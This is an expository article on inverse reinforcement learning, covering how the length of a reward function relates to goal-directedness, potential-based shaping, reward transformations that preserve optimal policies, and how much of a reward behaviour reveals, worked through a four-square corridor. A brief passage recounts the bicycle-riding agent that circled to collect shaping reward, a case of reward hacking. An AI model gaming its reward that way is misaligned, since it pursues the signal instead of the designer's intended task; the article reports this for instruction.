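# Equivalent reward functions and how to count the complexity of a reward

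## Why would anyone count the complexity of a reward function?

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent can do in an environment, to set out what the agent should achieve. Reward functions are the usual way to state a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The complexity of a reward function is the amount of information needed to write it down. It matters most to people who watch an agent from outside and want to know whether it pursues a goal. If one short reward function accounts for everything the agent does, that looks like evidence of a goal. But many reward functions, some short and some very long, account for the same behaviour equally well.

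### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the probabilities p(s'|s,a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Rawat and Rust use a reward R(s,a) that depends on the state and action. The more general form R(s,a,s') also depends on the next state, and averaging it over the possible next states gives a reward of the form R(s,a).

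A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the actions. To compare policies one adds up the reward that each collects, counting later reward for less. With discount factor γ, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ^t times its face value, and the sum over all steps is the discounted return. Where chance plays a part, one takes the expected value of that sum. An optimal policy has the highest expected discounted return from every state. Its return from state s, written V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

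$$V(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

In words, the best return from a state is the largest sum the agent can get by adding the next reward to the discounted best return from the state it reaches. For a finite MDP, the equation has exactly one solution, and the optimal actions are the ones that attain the maximum. So a reward and an environment together determine the optimal behaviour, except when actions tie.

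Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from the environment and the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to discover what natural systems, such as foraging animals, are optimising, and to teach machines skills by showing them an expert at work. Learning from an expert avoids writing the reward by hand, which for driving a car would mean weighing every consideration a driver has against every other.

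### Why a short reward looks like a goal

One could skip the reward and copy the expert's policy directly. Ng and Russell argue for learning the reward function partly because, in a sentence that Rawat and Rust quote, it "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does. Jordan Alexander quotes a stronger version in The Gradient's introduction to the subject, *Learning from humans* (2018), which says that the reward, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task.

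Chess illustrates Ng and Russell's point. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a few lines of code can check for checkmate, whereas a policy written out in full needs a move for every position that could arise on the board. Ng and Russell said only that the reward function is "often" the shorter description, and nothing guarantees that it will be this short. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips. Its reward function has 360 million parameters. That may still be far shorter than a list of the correct turn at every junction for every destination, but it is not short in absolute terms.

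Succinct rewards are linked to goals because all behaviour maximises some reward function, so maximising one is not enough to show that an agent has a goal. Take a lamp with a loose wire, and let the reward be 1 whenever the lamp does what it in fact does at that moment, and 0 otherwise. The lamp maximises this reward perfectly, but no one thinks that it wants anything. Writing that reward down means writing down the whole pattern of flickers, so it is no shorter than a plain record of what the lamp does. For the chess program, the reward is far shorter than a record of its behaviour. The proposal is therefore that an agent is goal-directed when a short reward function explains what it does, and more goal-directed the more space the reward saves.

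Laurent Orseau and colleagues put a version of this into practice in 2018. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they used inverse reinforcement learning with a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which favours functions with short programs, to compute the probability that an observed system was an "agent" and not "just a device". Ng and Russell instead took for granted that a system optimises a reward and wanted to know which one.

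The proposal needs the comparison with other descriptions because shortness alone is too weak a test. A very short reward ("1 for every push to the right") also explains the behavior of a machine whose lever is jammed to the right. But "it always pushes right" is at least as short and does not mention reward.

People who design agents have a second reason to count the bits in a reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must convey about their preferences before a very capable agent can safely maximise the resulting reward. They argue that the amount is impractically large for rewards on outcomes. Their measure is mutual information, the number of bits that the agent's reward carries about the designer's true reward. This can be zero even for a very long reward. A neural network with random weights may take millions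 of bits to write down and carry no information about what anybody wants. Length is the relevant quantity for judging goals from behaviour.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language, or code, so it depends on the code. For example, *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the description length of a policy as the fewest bits that encode it within the class of codes being considered. If a sender and receiver have agreed on a list of N equally likely options, specifying one takes log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight options and about 3.17 for nine. Fractional bits make sense as averages over many messages.

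Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to measure complexity in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual informal definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program in a standard programming language that prints x. For a function, it is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings of a million random digits have no description much shorter than themselves.

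This definition makes precise the idea that a reward can explain a policy. A program can print an optimal policy if it contains the reward, the rules of the environment and a solver for the Bellman equation with a fixed way of breaking ties. The policy's complexity can therefore exceed the combined length of the reward and the rules by at most the length of the solver, which is the same for every reward. Running time does not affect complexity, so the solver can be a short program even if it would take longer than the age of the universe to finish a game of chess.

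The measured complexity still depends somewhat on the choice of language. The shortest Lisp program for an object can be turned into a Python program by putting a Lisp interpreter written in Python in front of it, so the Python figure exceeds the Lisp figure by at most the length of the interpreter. The same holds in reverse. This is the invariance theorem. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) states it formally, saying that a change of universal machine shifts the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object.

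The constant hardly matters for large objects, but for small ones it can outweigh the differences being measured. An interpreter may run to thousands of bits, so if two rewards differ by thirty, the theorem does not determine which is simpler. For any particular reward, however complicated, one can even design a language that names it with a single symbol. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. No program can take an arbitrary object and return the length of its shortest description, because some candidate programs never halt and there is no general way to tell which. Finally, rewards are real numbers, most of which have no finite description, so one has to round them first or keep to rational numbers, as Shaw and colleagues do with the outputs of their networks.

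In practice, people choose a concrete code and say what it is. A common form is the two-part code, in which the sender first transmits a hypothesis and then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the data. For behaviour, the hypothesis is the reward, and the second part specifies every choice that the reward leaves open. Counting the second part penalises trivial rewards. Under a reward of zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so, as The Gradient points out, that reward is always a formally correct answer to the inverse problem. It is also the shortest reward, but it leaves every choice open, so the sender has to transmit the whole policy in the second part.

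Ng and Russell had already built a preference for simplicity into their first algorithms. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero, and they also favoured rewards that clearly separate the expert's action from the next best one. By Rawat and Rust's account, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir later showed that this amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours sparse ones. Every prior has a corresponding ideal code, in which an option with probability q takes −log₂ q bits. In effect, the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning chose among rewards partly by the length of their codes.

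### A corridor of four squares

All of this can be counted in a small example. Four squares in a row are numbered 1 to 4. The agent can start on any square and has two actions, left and right, which always move it one square in that direction, except that an agent pushing against the wall at either end stays where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. The reward, R0, is 1 for pushing right on square 4 and 0 for every other move.

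An agent at square 4 that keeps pushing right collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Starting one square farther away multiplies this return by 0.9. The table shows the return from making each of the eight possible moves and then going right forever.

| Square | Action | Next square | R0 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 6.561 |
| 1 | right | 2 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 2 | left | 1 | 0 | 6.561 |
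| 2 | right | 3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 3 | left | 2 | 0 | 7.29 |
| 3 | right | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | left | 3 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 4 | right | 4 | 1 | 10 |

Right beats left in every square, so the optimal policy is to go right everywhere, and there are no ties.

To put a price on rewards in the corridor, use the following code, which comes from no published paper and has only simplicity to recommend it. State how many of the eight moves have a non-zero reward: a number from 0 to 8, so log₂ 9 bits. State which ones they are. Then spend 8 bits on the value of each. For a reward with k non-zero entries the total is

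$$L(R)=\log_2 9+\log_2\binom{8}{k}+8k$$

| Non-zero moves | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 3.2 | 14.2 | 24.0 | 33.0 | 41.3 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 67.2 |

R0 has one non-zero entry and takes 14.2 bits to encode: 3.2 for the number of non-zero entries, 3 to identify the move and 8 for the value. The code assumes that sender and receiver both know the corridor and how to solve it, so the message includes neither. It also assumes that they share a list of 256 non-zero values containing every number the example needs, so −0.729 takes as many bits as 1. A more realistic code would use more bits for decimals like −0.729.

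By this measure the succinctness premise is false in the corridor. Writing down the policy directly, by naming left or right for each of the four squares, takes 4 bits, while the reward takes 14.2. The reward is shorter only in larger environments. In a corridor of n squares the policy table takes n bits, while a reward for pushing right at the far end takes log₂(2n+1) + log₂(2n) + 8. The reward is shorter from 19 squares on, and at a thousand squares it needs about 30 bits while the table needs a thousand. (A better code for policies would have a short phrase for "right everywhere", but in a large maze, where the correct turn differs from junction to junction, there may be no such phrase.) The four-square corridor can still show what goes wrong when one tries to measure the length of a reward.

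Many rewards besides R0 make going right the best policy. A reward of 1 for every move to the right, from any of the four squares, does so too, but it has four non-zero entries and takes 41.3 bits to describe. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for some function Φ of the states, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and it can make all eight entries non-zero, which takes 67.2 bits. An agent that optimises any of these rewards walks to the right-hand wall and keeps pushing against it. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy, and it does little harm if the aim is only to imitate the agent, since any of the rewards will do. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge how simple the agent's goal is by the length of its reward, because two observers can watch the same agent, write down two correct rewards and disagree almost fivefold about the complexity of its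 goal.

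## Which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The corridor has many correct rewards because there are several ways to alter a reward without changing the best behaviour. The best-known way came out of attempts to speed up learning. An agent whose only reward lies at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can change the task. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes the case of Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

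Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of hint that no agent can exploit like this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. On every move, add the discounted potential of the state the agent reaches and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Klassen's version of the bicycle problem is an example of potential shaping. There is no discounting, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. The shaping therefore adds 3 to the reward for a step forward, subtracts 3 for a step back, and adds nothing overall for a full lap.

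### The potential shaping theorem

The theorem is that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. To prove it, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the shaping terms alone over the first T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every state between the first and the last enters this sum twice. The agent gains γ^tΦ(s_t) on arriving at s_t and loses the same amount on leaving it, so the two cancel and the sum telescopes. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term γ^TΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows. Over an endless path, then, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since this holds on every path, it also holds on average when chance plays a part. Writing V^π(s) for the expected return of a policy π from state s, we get

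$$V'^{\pi}(s)=V^{\pi}(s)-\Phi(s)$$

All policies lose the same amount from the same starting point, so their ranking, including which policy is best, does not change. The proof does not depend on the transition probabilities, so the result holds in any environment.

Klassen's slides show the same result using the Bellman equation. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the old reward gives the equation for the shaped reward, with V(s) − Φ(s) in place of V(s). That equation has only one solution, so V(s) − Φ(s) must be the new optimal return.

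Here are two shaped versions of the corridor's reward R0, with discount 0.9. The first uses potentials of 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for squares 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the second uses each square's number as its potential, Φ(s) = s.

| Square | Action | R0 | Shaped with 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 | Shaped with Φ(s) = s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | −0.729 | −0.1 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | left | 0 | −1.539 | −1.1 |
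| 2 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | left | 0 | −1.71 | −1.2 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | left | 0 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| 4 | right | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The first potential is the optimal return. With it, every move to the right has a reward of 0, and every move to the left has a negative reward equal in size to what the agent loses by going left once and then right for ever. On square 4, for example, going left first brings 8.1 instead of 10, so the reward for that move is −1.9. The agent no longer has to look ahead, because the best move is the one with the highest immediate reward. Klassen remarks that this potential would make learning easy. But anyone who can supply it has already solved the task.

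The second potential makes all eight entries non-zero, but they still describe the same task, though this is hard to see from the column. An agent that goes right from square 1 collects 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.729 × 6 = 6.29, which is the original 7.29 minus the potential of square 1. The 6 is the value of pushing right on square 4 forever, 0.6 / 0.1. The three columns have one, four and eight non-zero entries, so they take very different numbers of bits to write down.

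### Episodes that end, and the wrong discount

The proof works only if the last term, γ^TΦ(s_T), vanishes, which it may not do if the task can end. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the potential to be zero at terminal states, where the episode is over.

Otherwise the best behaviour can change, as it does if the corridor has a door at each end. Leaving by the right-hand door, from square 4, ends the episode with a reward of 1, and leaving by the left-hand door, from square 1, ends it with a reward of 0. The best plan is to leave on the right. If the state beyond the left-hand door is given a potential of 10 and every other state 0, leaving on the left earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. That is worth 6.56 even to an agent that has to walk there from square 4, so the agent always leaves on the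 left. If the episode continued, the agent would stay beyond the door and receive 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step, a discounted total of −9, which would cancel the 9. Because the episode ends, the agent keeps the 9.

A constant shift, which adds the same number c to every reward, has the same weakness. It is a form of potential shaping. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1) produces it, since γΦ − Φ = c. Adding 1 to every reward in the original corridor raises every return by 10 and changes nothing else. With doors at the ends, however, the same shift makes it better never to leave, because leaving from square 4 now brings 2, while pacing up and down for ever brings 10.

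Shaping also depends on the discount. Suppose a designer shapes with γ₁ but the agent discounts with γ₂. The added term splits into two parts:

$$\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\Phi(s')$$

The bracket is harmless shaping for this agent. The remainder is a real reward for arriving at s', and a large enough potential can make it arbitrarily large, however close the two discounts are. For example, if square 1 has a potential of 100, the other squares have 0, and R0 is shaped with a discount of 0.9, then an agent with discount 0.9 still walks right. But an agent with discount 0.8 in effect receives an extra 10 for each step that ends on square 1, so it walks to the left-hand wall and stays there. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a mismatch can change the optimal policy in every environment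 where the agent's actions affect where it goes.

Some systems revise their hints during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) surveys these systems and states the classical guarantee for a potential that does not change over time. The guarantee also holds for a changing potential, as long as the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on arriving there, because the two terms still cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) credits this extension to Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who let the potential depend on the time step as well as the state. The terms do not cancel if a system revises a state's potential after adding it when the agent arrives and before subtracting it when the agent leaves.

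### Is shaping the only safe addition?

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other addition to the reward may make a worse policy optimal, "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". An addition F counts as safe here only if it preserves the optimal policies for every original reward and in every environment that might be the real one. According to Jenner and colleagues, the 1999 proof assumes complete ignorance of the dynamics, so any action might lead from any state to any other.

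Designers usually know more than that. In a grid world, they may not know where the walls are, but they know that the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues showed that shaping is still the only safe addition under a much weaker condition. The condition is that if the agent could go from a state to either of two others, one action could take it to the first and a different action could take it to the second.

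The corridor meets this condition, and the proof for it is short. When the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. If F is safe, every policy must also be optimal under F alone, so both moves from a square s have the same value V_F(s). Therefore F(s,a,s') + γV_F(s') = V_F(s) for each of the eight moves. Setting Φ = −V_F and rearranging gives F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F is potential shaping.

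This argument assumes that F must work for every original reward. Once the reward is known as well, other additions are safe. Adding 1 for moves to the right on squares 1, 2 and 3 turns R0 into a reward of 1 for every move to the right, and going right is still best. No potential produces that addition, because the rewards for moving left have not changed, which forces all four potentials to be zero. The converse therefore describes what a designer can safely add without knowing the original reward. An observer who knows the environment and wants all the rewards that fit the behaviour needs a longer list of transformations.

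### Scaling and redistribution

Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant, R' = cR with c > 0. This multiplies every policy's return by c, so the policy ordering stays the same under any dynamics and discount. A factor of zero would make all policies tie, and a negative one would reverse the ordering.

A change that keeps the rewards in the same order can still alter the best behaviour. If we add to R0 a reward of 0.5 for pushing left on square 1, an agent on that square can collect 5 by pushing against the left-hand wall for ever, or 7.29 by going right, so it goes right. If we then raise the 0.5 to 0.8 and leave the 0s and the 1 alone, the rewards are in the same order as before, but pushing against the wall is now worth 8, so the agent stays. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts call such a change a zero-preserving monotonic transformation, because it keeps the order of the rewards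 and keeps zero at zero.

In a deterministic environment, knowing the order of whole returns, rather than of single rewards, is enough to determine the best behaviour, because the agent can pick the best path. Skalse and colleagues note that this is not enough in stochastic environments. For example, a certain return of 5 is better on average than an even chance of 0 or 9, which averages 4.5. Squaring these returns keeps them in order but makes the gamble better, with an average of 40.5 against 25.

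Successor redistribution (S'-redistribution in the papers) makes use of chance. It moves reward between the possible next states while the average for each state and action stays the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R'(s,a,s')\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')\big]\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

Suppose the corridor floor is slippery at square 2, so that a push to the right takes the agent to square 3 with probability 0.8 and leaves it on square 2 with probability 0.2. If we add 10 to the reward when the push succeeds and subtract 40 when it fails, the average change is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. A policy's expected return depends on the reward only through these averages, so every policy's expected return stays the same. Redistribution can also assign any reward to a move that can't happen, such as pushing left on square 4 and landing on square 1. In the ordinary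 corridor, where each action has only one possible result, redistribution can change only the rewards for these impossible moves.

This equivalence holds only while the dynamics stay the same. If the floor dries, each push from square 2 to square 3 gives the agent the extra 10 without the compensating loss. The agent then does best to move back and forth between the two squares, which is worth about 52.6 from square 2, compared with 18.1 for walking on to the wall. Skalse and Abate give a starker example, in which two rewards are equivalent in every respect on a slippery grid and both favour going right. Once the grid stops being slippery, one favours going right and the other favours going left.

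### Same best policy, different ranking

All these changes preserve the ranking of every policy. If only the best policy matters, there is far more freedom. An optimality-preserving transformation replaces R by any reward R' for which there is a function ψ of the states such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R'(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s)$$

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal under R. This is the Bellman equation with ψ as the new optimal return. One picks the new returns freely, sets the rewards of the optimal actions to match, and makes every other action worse by any margin. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment if and only if they differ by such a transformation. Shaping, scaling and redistribution are all special cases.

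If ψ = 10 on every square of the corridor, each move to the right must have reward 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1, and each move to the left can have any reward below 1. Setting the rewards for moving left to 0 gives the reward of 1 for every move to the right. Setting them to −1000 would leave the best behaviour unchanged too.

These rewards have the same best policy but can rank other policies differently. For example, suppose the agent starts on a random square and follows one of two bad policies. The first goes left on squares 1 to 3 and right on square 4. The second goes right on squares 1 to 3 and left on square 4, so it ends up stepping back and forth between squares 3 and 4. Under R0, the first policy averages 2.5 and the second averages 0, because it never pushes right on square 4. Under the reward of 1 for every move to the right, the first still averages 2.5, but the second averages about 5.5.

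Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that, for a given environment and discount, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

The arguments above prove one direction, since each of the three changes preserves the ranking. For the other direction, Skalse and Abate describe a policy by its occupancy measure η^π, which lists how often the policy makes each move, counting later moves for less. The policy's expected return J(π) is then a weighted sum of the rewards:

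$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a,s'}\eta^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

The occupancy measures of all policies form a region with |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Two linear functions rank all points in such a region the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple corresponds to positive scaling, and the constant to changes in the reward that shift every policy's return by the same amount. Skalse and Abate count the dimensions of the space of such changes and find that shaping and redistribution span it, so there is no fourth kind.

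Two rewards can agree in all environments and still differ by more than shaping and scaling, even though redistribution depends on the dynamics. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample. Suppose one reward gives 1 if the agent takes a certain action in a certain state and stays there, and 0.5 if the action moves it to a second state. Another reward swaps these two numbers, and both rewards give 0 for everything else. Whatever the dynamics, only that one action has a non-zero average reward, and the average is positive under both rewards. The two sets of averages are therefore positive multiples of each other, so the rankings agree. But the multiple changes with the dynamics, so no single scaling turns one reward into the other. If the rewards must also agree on every lottery over whole paths, including lotteries that no policy could bring about, then they can differ only by shaping and scaling.

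### How many numbers are left?

Counting dimensions also shows how much of a reward affects the ranking of policies. A full table R(s,a,s') for the corridor has 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 entries. Redistribution can set the 24 entries for impossible moves to anything, which leaves 8 free numbers. Shaping uses one potential for each of the 4 squares, so it removes 4 of these. Scaling removes 1 more, leaving 3 that affect the ranking.

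| | Corridor | In general |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 32 | \|S\|²\|A\| |
| After successor redistribution | 8 | \|S\|\|A\| |
| After potential shaping | 4 | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) |
| After positive scaling | 3 | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) − 1 |

The general count is the same in stochastic environments, where redistribution reduces the rewards for each state and action to one average. This requires at least two actions and a reward under which some policies are better than others.

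The three numbers for the corridor can be calculated from any reward by using the return from always going right under that reward as the potential. Every move to the right then has reward 0, and only the four moves to the left can have nonzero rewards. For R0 these are −0.729, −1.539, −1.71 and −1.9. Dividing by 1.9 to remove the scale gives about −0.384, −0.81, −0.9 and −1, and the first three determine the ranking of all policies. The reward of 1 for every move to the right gives −1 for all four moves to the left, so it ranks the bad policies differently from R0.

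### Shaping as a gradient

Jenner and colleagues use an analogy from physics to describe shaping, treating the states of an environment as points on a map and the potential Φ as height. A hiker's gain in height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. The shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the slope along a move, or gradient, with a discount included. They call a reward conservative if all endless paths from the same state have the same return, so an agent has no reason to prefer one of those paths to another. They prove that the conservative rewards are exactly the gradients of bounded potentials. They also show that every reward on a finite map splits in exactly one way into a gradient, which is the only part that shaping changes, and a remainder whose divergence is zero. The divergence of a state compares the reward on moves out of it with the discounted reward on moves into it.

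Jenner and colleagues call two two-step paths with the same start and end a diamond, and they call the difference between the paths' returns the curl. A gradient has zero curl on every diamond, so a nonzero curl shows that part of the reward is not a gradient. Conversely, a reward with zero curl on every diamond is a gradient if any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state at the next step, as they can in the corridor.

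Applying this to the corridor, which their paper does not do, gives one diamond for each square. The agent first moves right or left and is back where it started after two steps, counting a push against the wall at either end as a step. Under R0, both routes from squares 1, 2 and 3 give a return of 0. From square 4, pushing right twice gives 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, while stepping left and coming back gives 0. The four differences in return are 0, 0, 0 and 1.9.

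Both shaped rewards give the same four numbers. With Φ(s) = s, for example, the two routes from square 4 yield 1.14 and −0.76, which again differ by 1.9. The reward of 1 for every move to the right gives 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 instead. Two rewards on the corridor's eight moves differ by shaping exactly when they give the same four numbers, and they rank all policies alike exactly when one reward's four numbers are a positive multiple of the other's.

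## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour?

If two rewards lead to the same choices, an observer can't tell which one the agent has, however long they watch. Skalse and colleagues formalise this by treating a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward and returns everything the observer could ever see, such as the agent's whole policy. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and colleagues call the division of all rewards into these groups the invariance partition of f. With unlimited data, the observer learns only which group contains the true reward.

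Each use of a reward, such as computing an optimal policy, also partitions rewards into groups that give the same result. A data source is sufficient for a use if any two rewards it cannot distinguish give the same result. By this standard, it is easy to learn enough to imitate an agent in one environment but hard to learn the length of its reward, because rewards that the data cannot distinguish can have very different lengths.

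### What each kind of data leaves open

Perfect behaviour reveals the least about an agent's reward. If an agent takes only optimal actions, and sometimes takes each of them when several tie, the observer learns which actions are best in each state. Skalse and colleagues proved that this information determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. In the corridor, the observer can't rule out any reward that makes going right the best choice on every square.

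If the observer sees only the paths that the agent takes, they can learn even less about the reward, because an optimal agent doesn't go everywhere. Suppose the agent always starts on square 3. It walks to square 4 and stays there, so the observer never sees what it would do on squares 1 and 2. The reward for pushing against the left-hand wall could be 1.1 per step, compared with 1 for the right-hand wall. Pushing left would then be worth 11 from square 1 but only 0.81 × 11 = 8.91 from square 3. Going right from square 3 is worth 9, so the agent would still go right.

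Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume a noisier agent. One model is the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βA(s,a)). A(s,a) is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, with a size equal to what the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. A higher β means fewer mistakes. The other model is the soft-optimal policy, which maximises the reward plus λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Under both models, the agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. Skalse and colleagues proved that either policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution if the observer knows its parameter (β or λ).

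People can also supply data by comparing paths. Skalse and colleagues showed that if people rank lotteries, which are gambles over whole paths, by expected return, the ranking determines the reward up to positive scaling and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Equal starting potentials shift all returns by the same amount, which preserves the ranking. Successor redistribution can change the ranking, because a path shows which state the agent landed in. Someone who compares paths can therefore tell a reward for a successful push from a reward for a slip.

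The last column below shows how many of the corridor's eight rewards for possible moves could still be chosen freely, assuming that the agent can start on any square and the observer knows the noise level.

| Data | What stays open | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | 8, within limits |
| Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal policy | Shaping and successor redistribution | 4 |
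| Preferences over lotteries of paths | Shaping with equal starting potentials, scaling | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | Shaping with equal starting potentials | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of paths | Nothing | 0 |

If the agent can start on any square, equal starting potentials mean that all four squares have the same potential, which only adds a constant to every reward. The rewards for impossible moves are undetermined in every row.

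### Why mistakes are informative

Noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones because the frequency of a mistake depends on how much return is lost by making it. In the corridor, the return lost by going left once rises from 0.729 on square 1 to 1.9 on square 4, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes left 33%, 18%, 15% and 13% of the time on squares 1 to 4. On each square, the logarithm of the odds of going right equals this loss, so an observer can use the agent's choices to calculate the four numbers that remain after shaping. An optimal agent never goes left, so its choices don't reveal these numbers.

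The same holds for people who compare paths. Someone who never errs always chooses a return of 10 over a return of 9 or 8.1. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, they choose the 10 over the 9 in 73% of cases and over the 8.1 in 87%. Noisy choices between a single move and an empty path, which has a return of 0, even reveal the reward of that move. Error-free comparisons of parts of paths reveal only an order, which may be too little to find the optimal policy when chance plays a part. Choices involving lotteries can provide the information that is missing without noise. Someone who is indifferent between starting on square 2 and a gamble with a 30% chance of square 4 and a 70% chance of square 1 reveals how far apart the three returns of 8.1, 10 and 7.29 are.

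A known noise level also fixes the scale. If β is known to be 1, log-odds of 1.9 mean a loss of 1.9. If β is unknown, they could equally mean a loss of 0.95 with β = 2, and the observer learns only the ratios of the four numbers. For soft-optimal agents, doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) therefore sets the noise level to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units. This scale is a convention that no observation of one agent could correct.

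These results require unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form. With β = 10, the agent on square 4 would go left about once in 180 million choices, so in practice no one would learn how much reward that mistake loses. Inferring the form of the noise along with the reward doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner that prefers the simplest combination of reward and decision procedure always has degenerate solutions available.

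### Every reward behind a soft-optimal policy

For soft-optimal agents there is a formula for all the rewards that fit. Write r(s,a) for the reward averaged over the possible next states, and V(s) for the agent's expected discounted total of rewards and entropy bonuses from state s. The Bellman equation has a soft version, in which a smooth function replaces the maximum:

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

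The soft-optimal policy is π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

So every reward behind the policy has this form. The observer knows π but not V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that behaviour puts no constraint on V at all. With λ = 1, the rewards that yield π are exactly

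$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+\nu(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]$$

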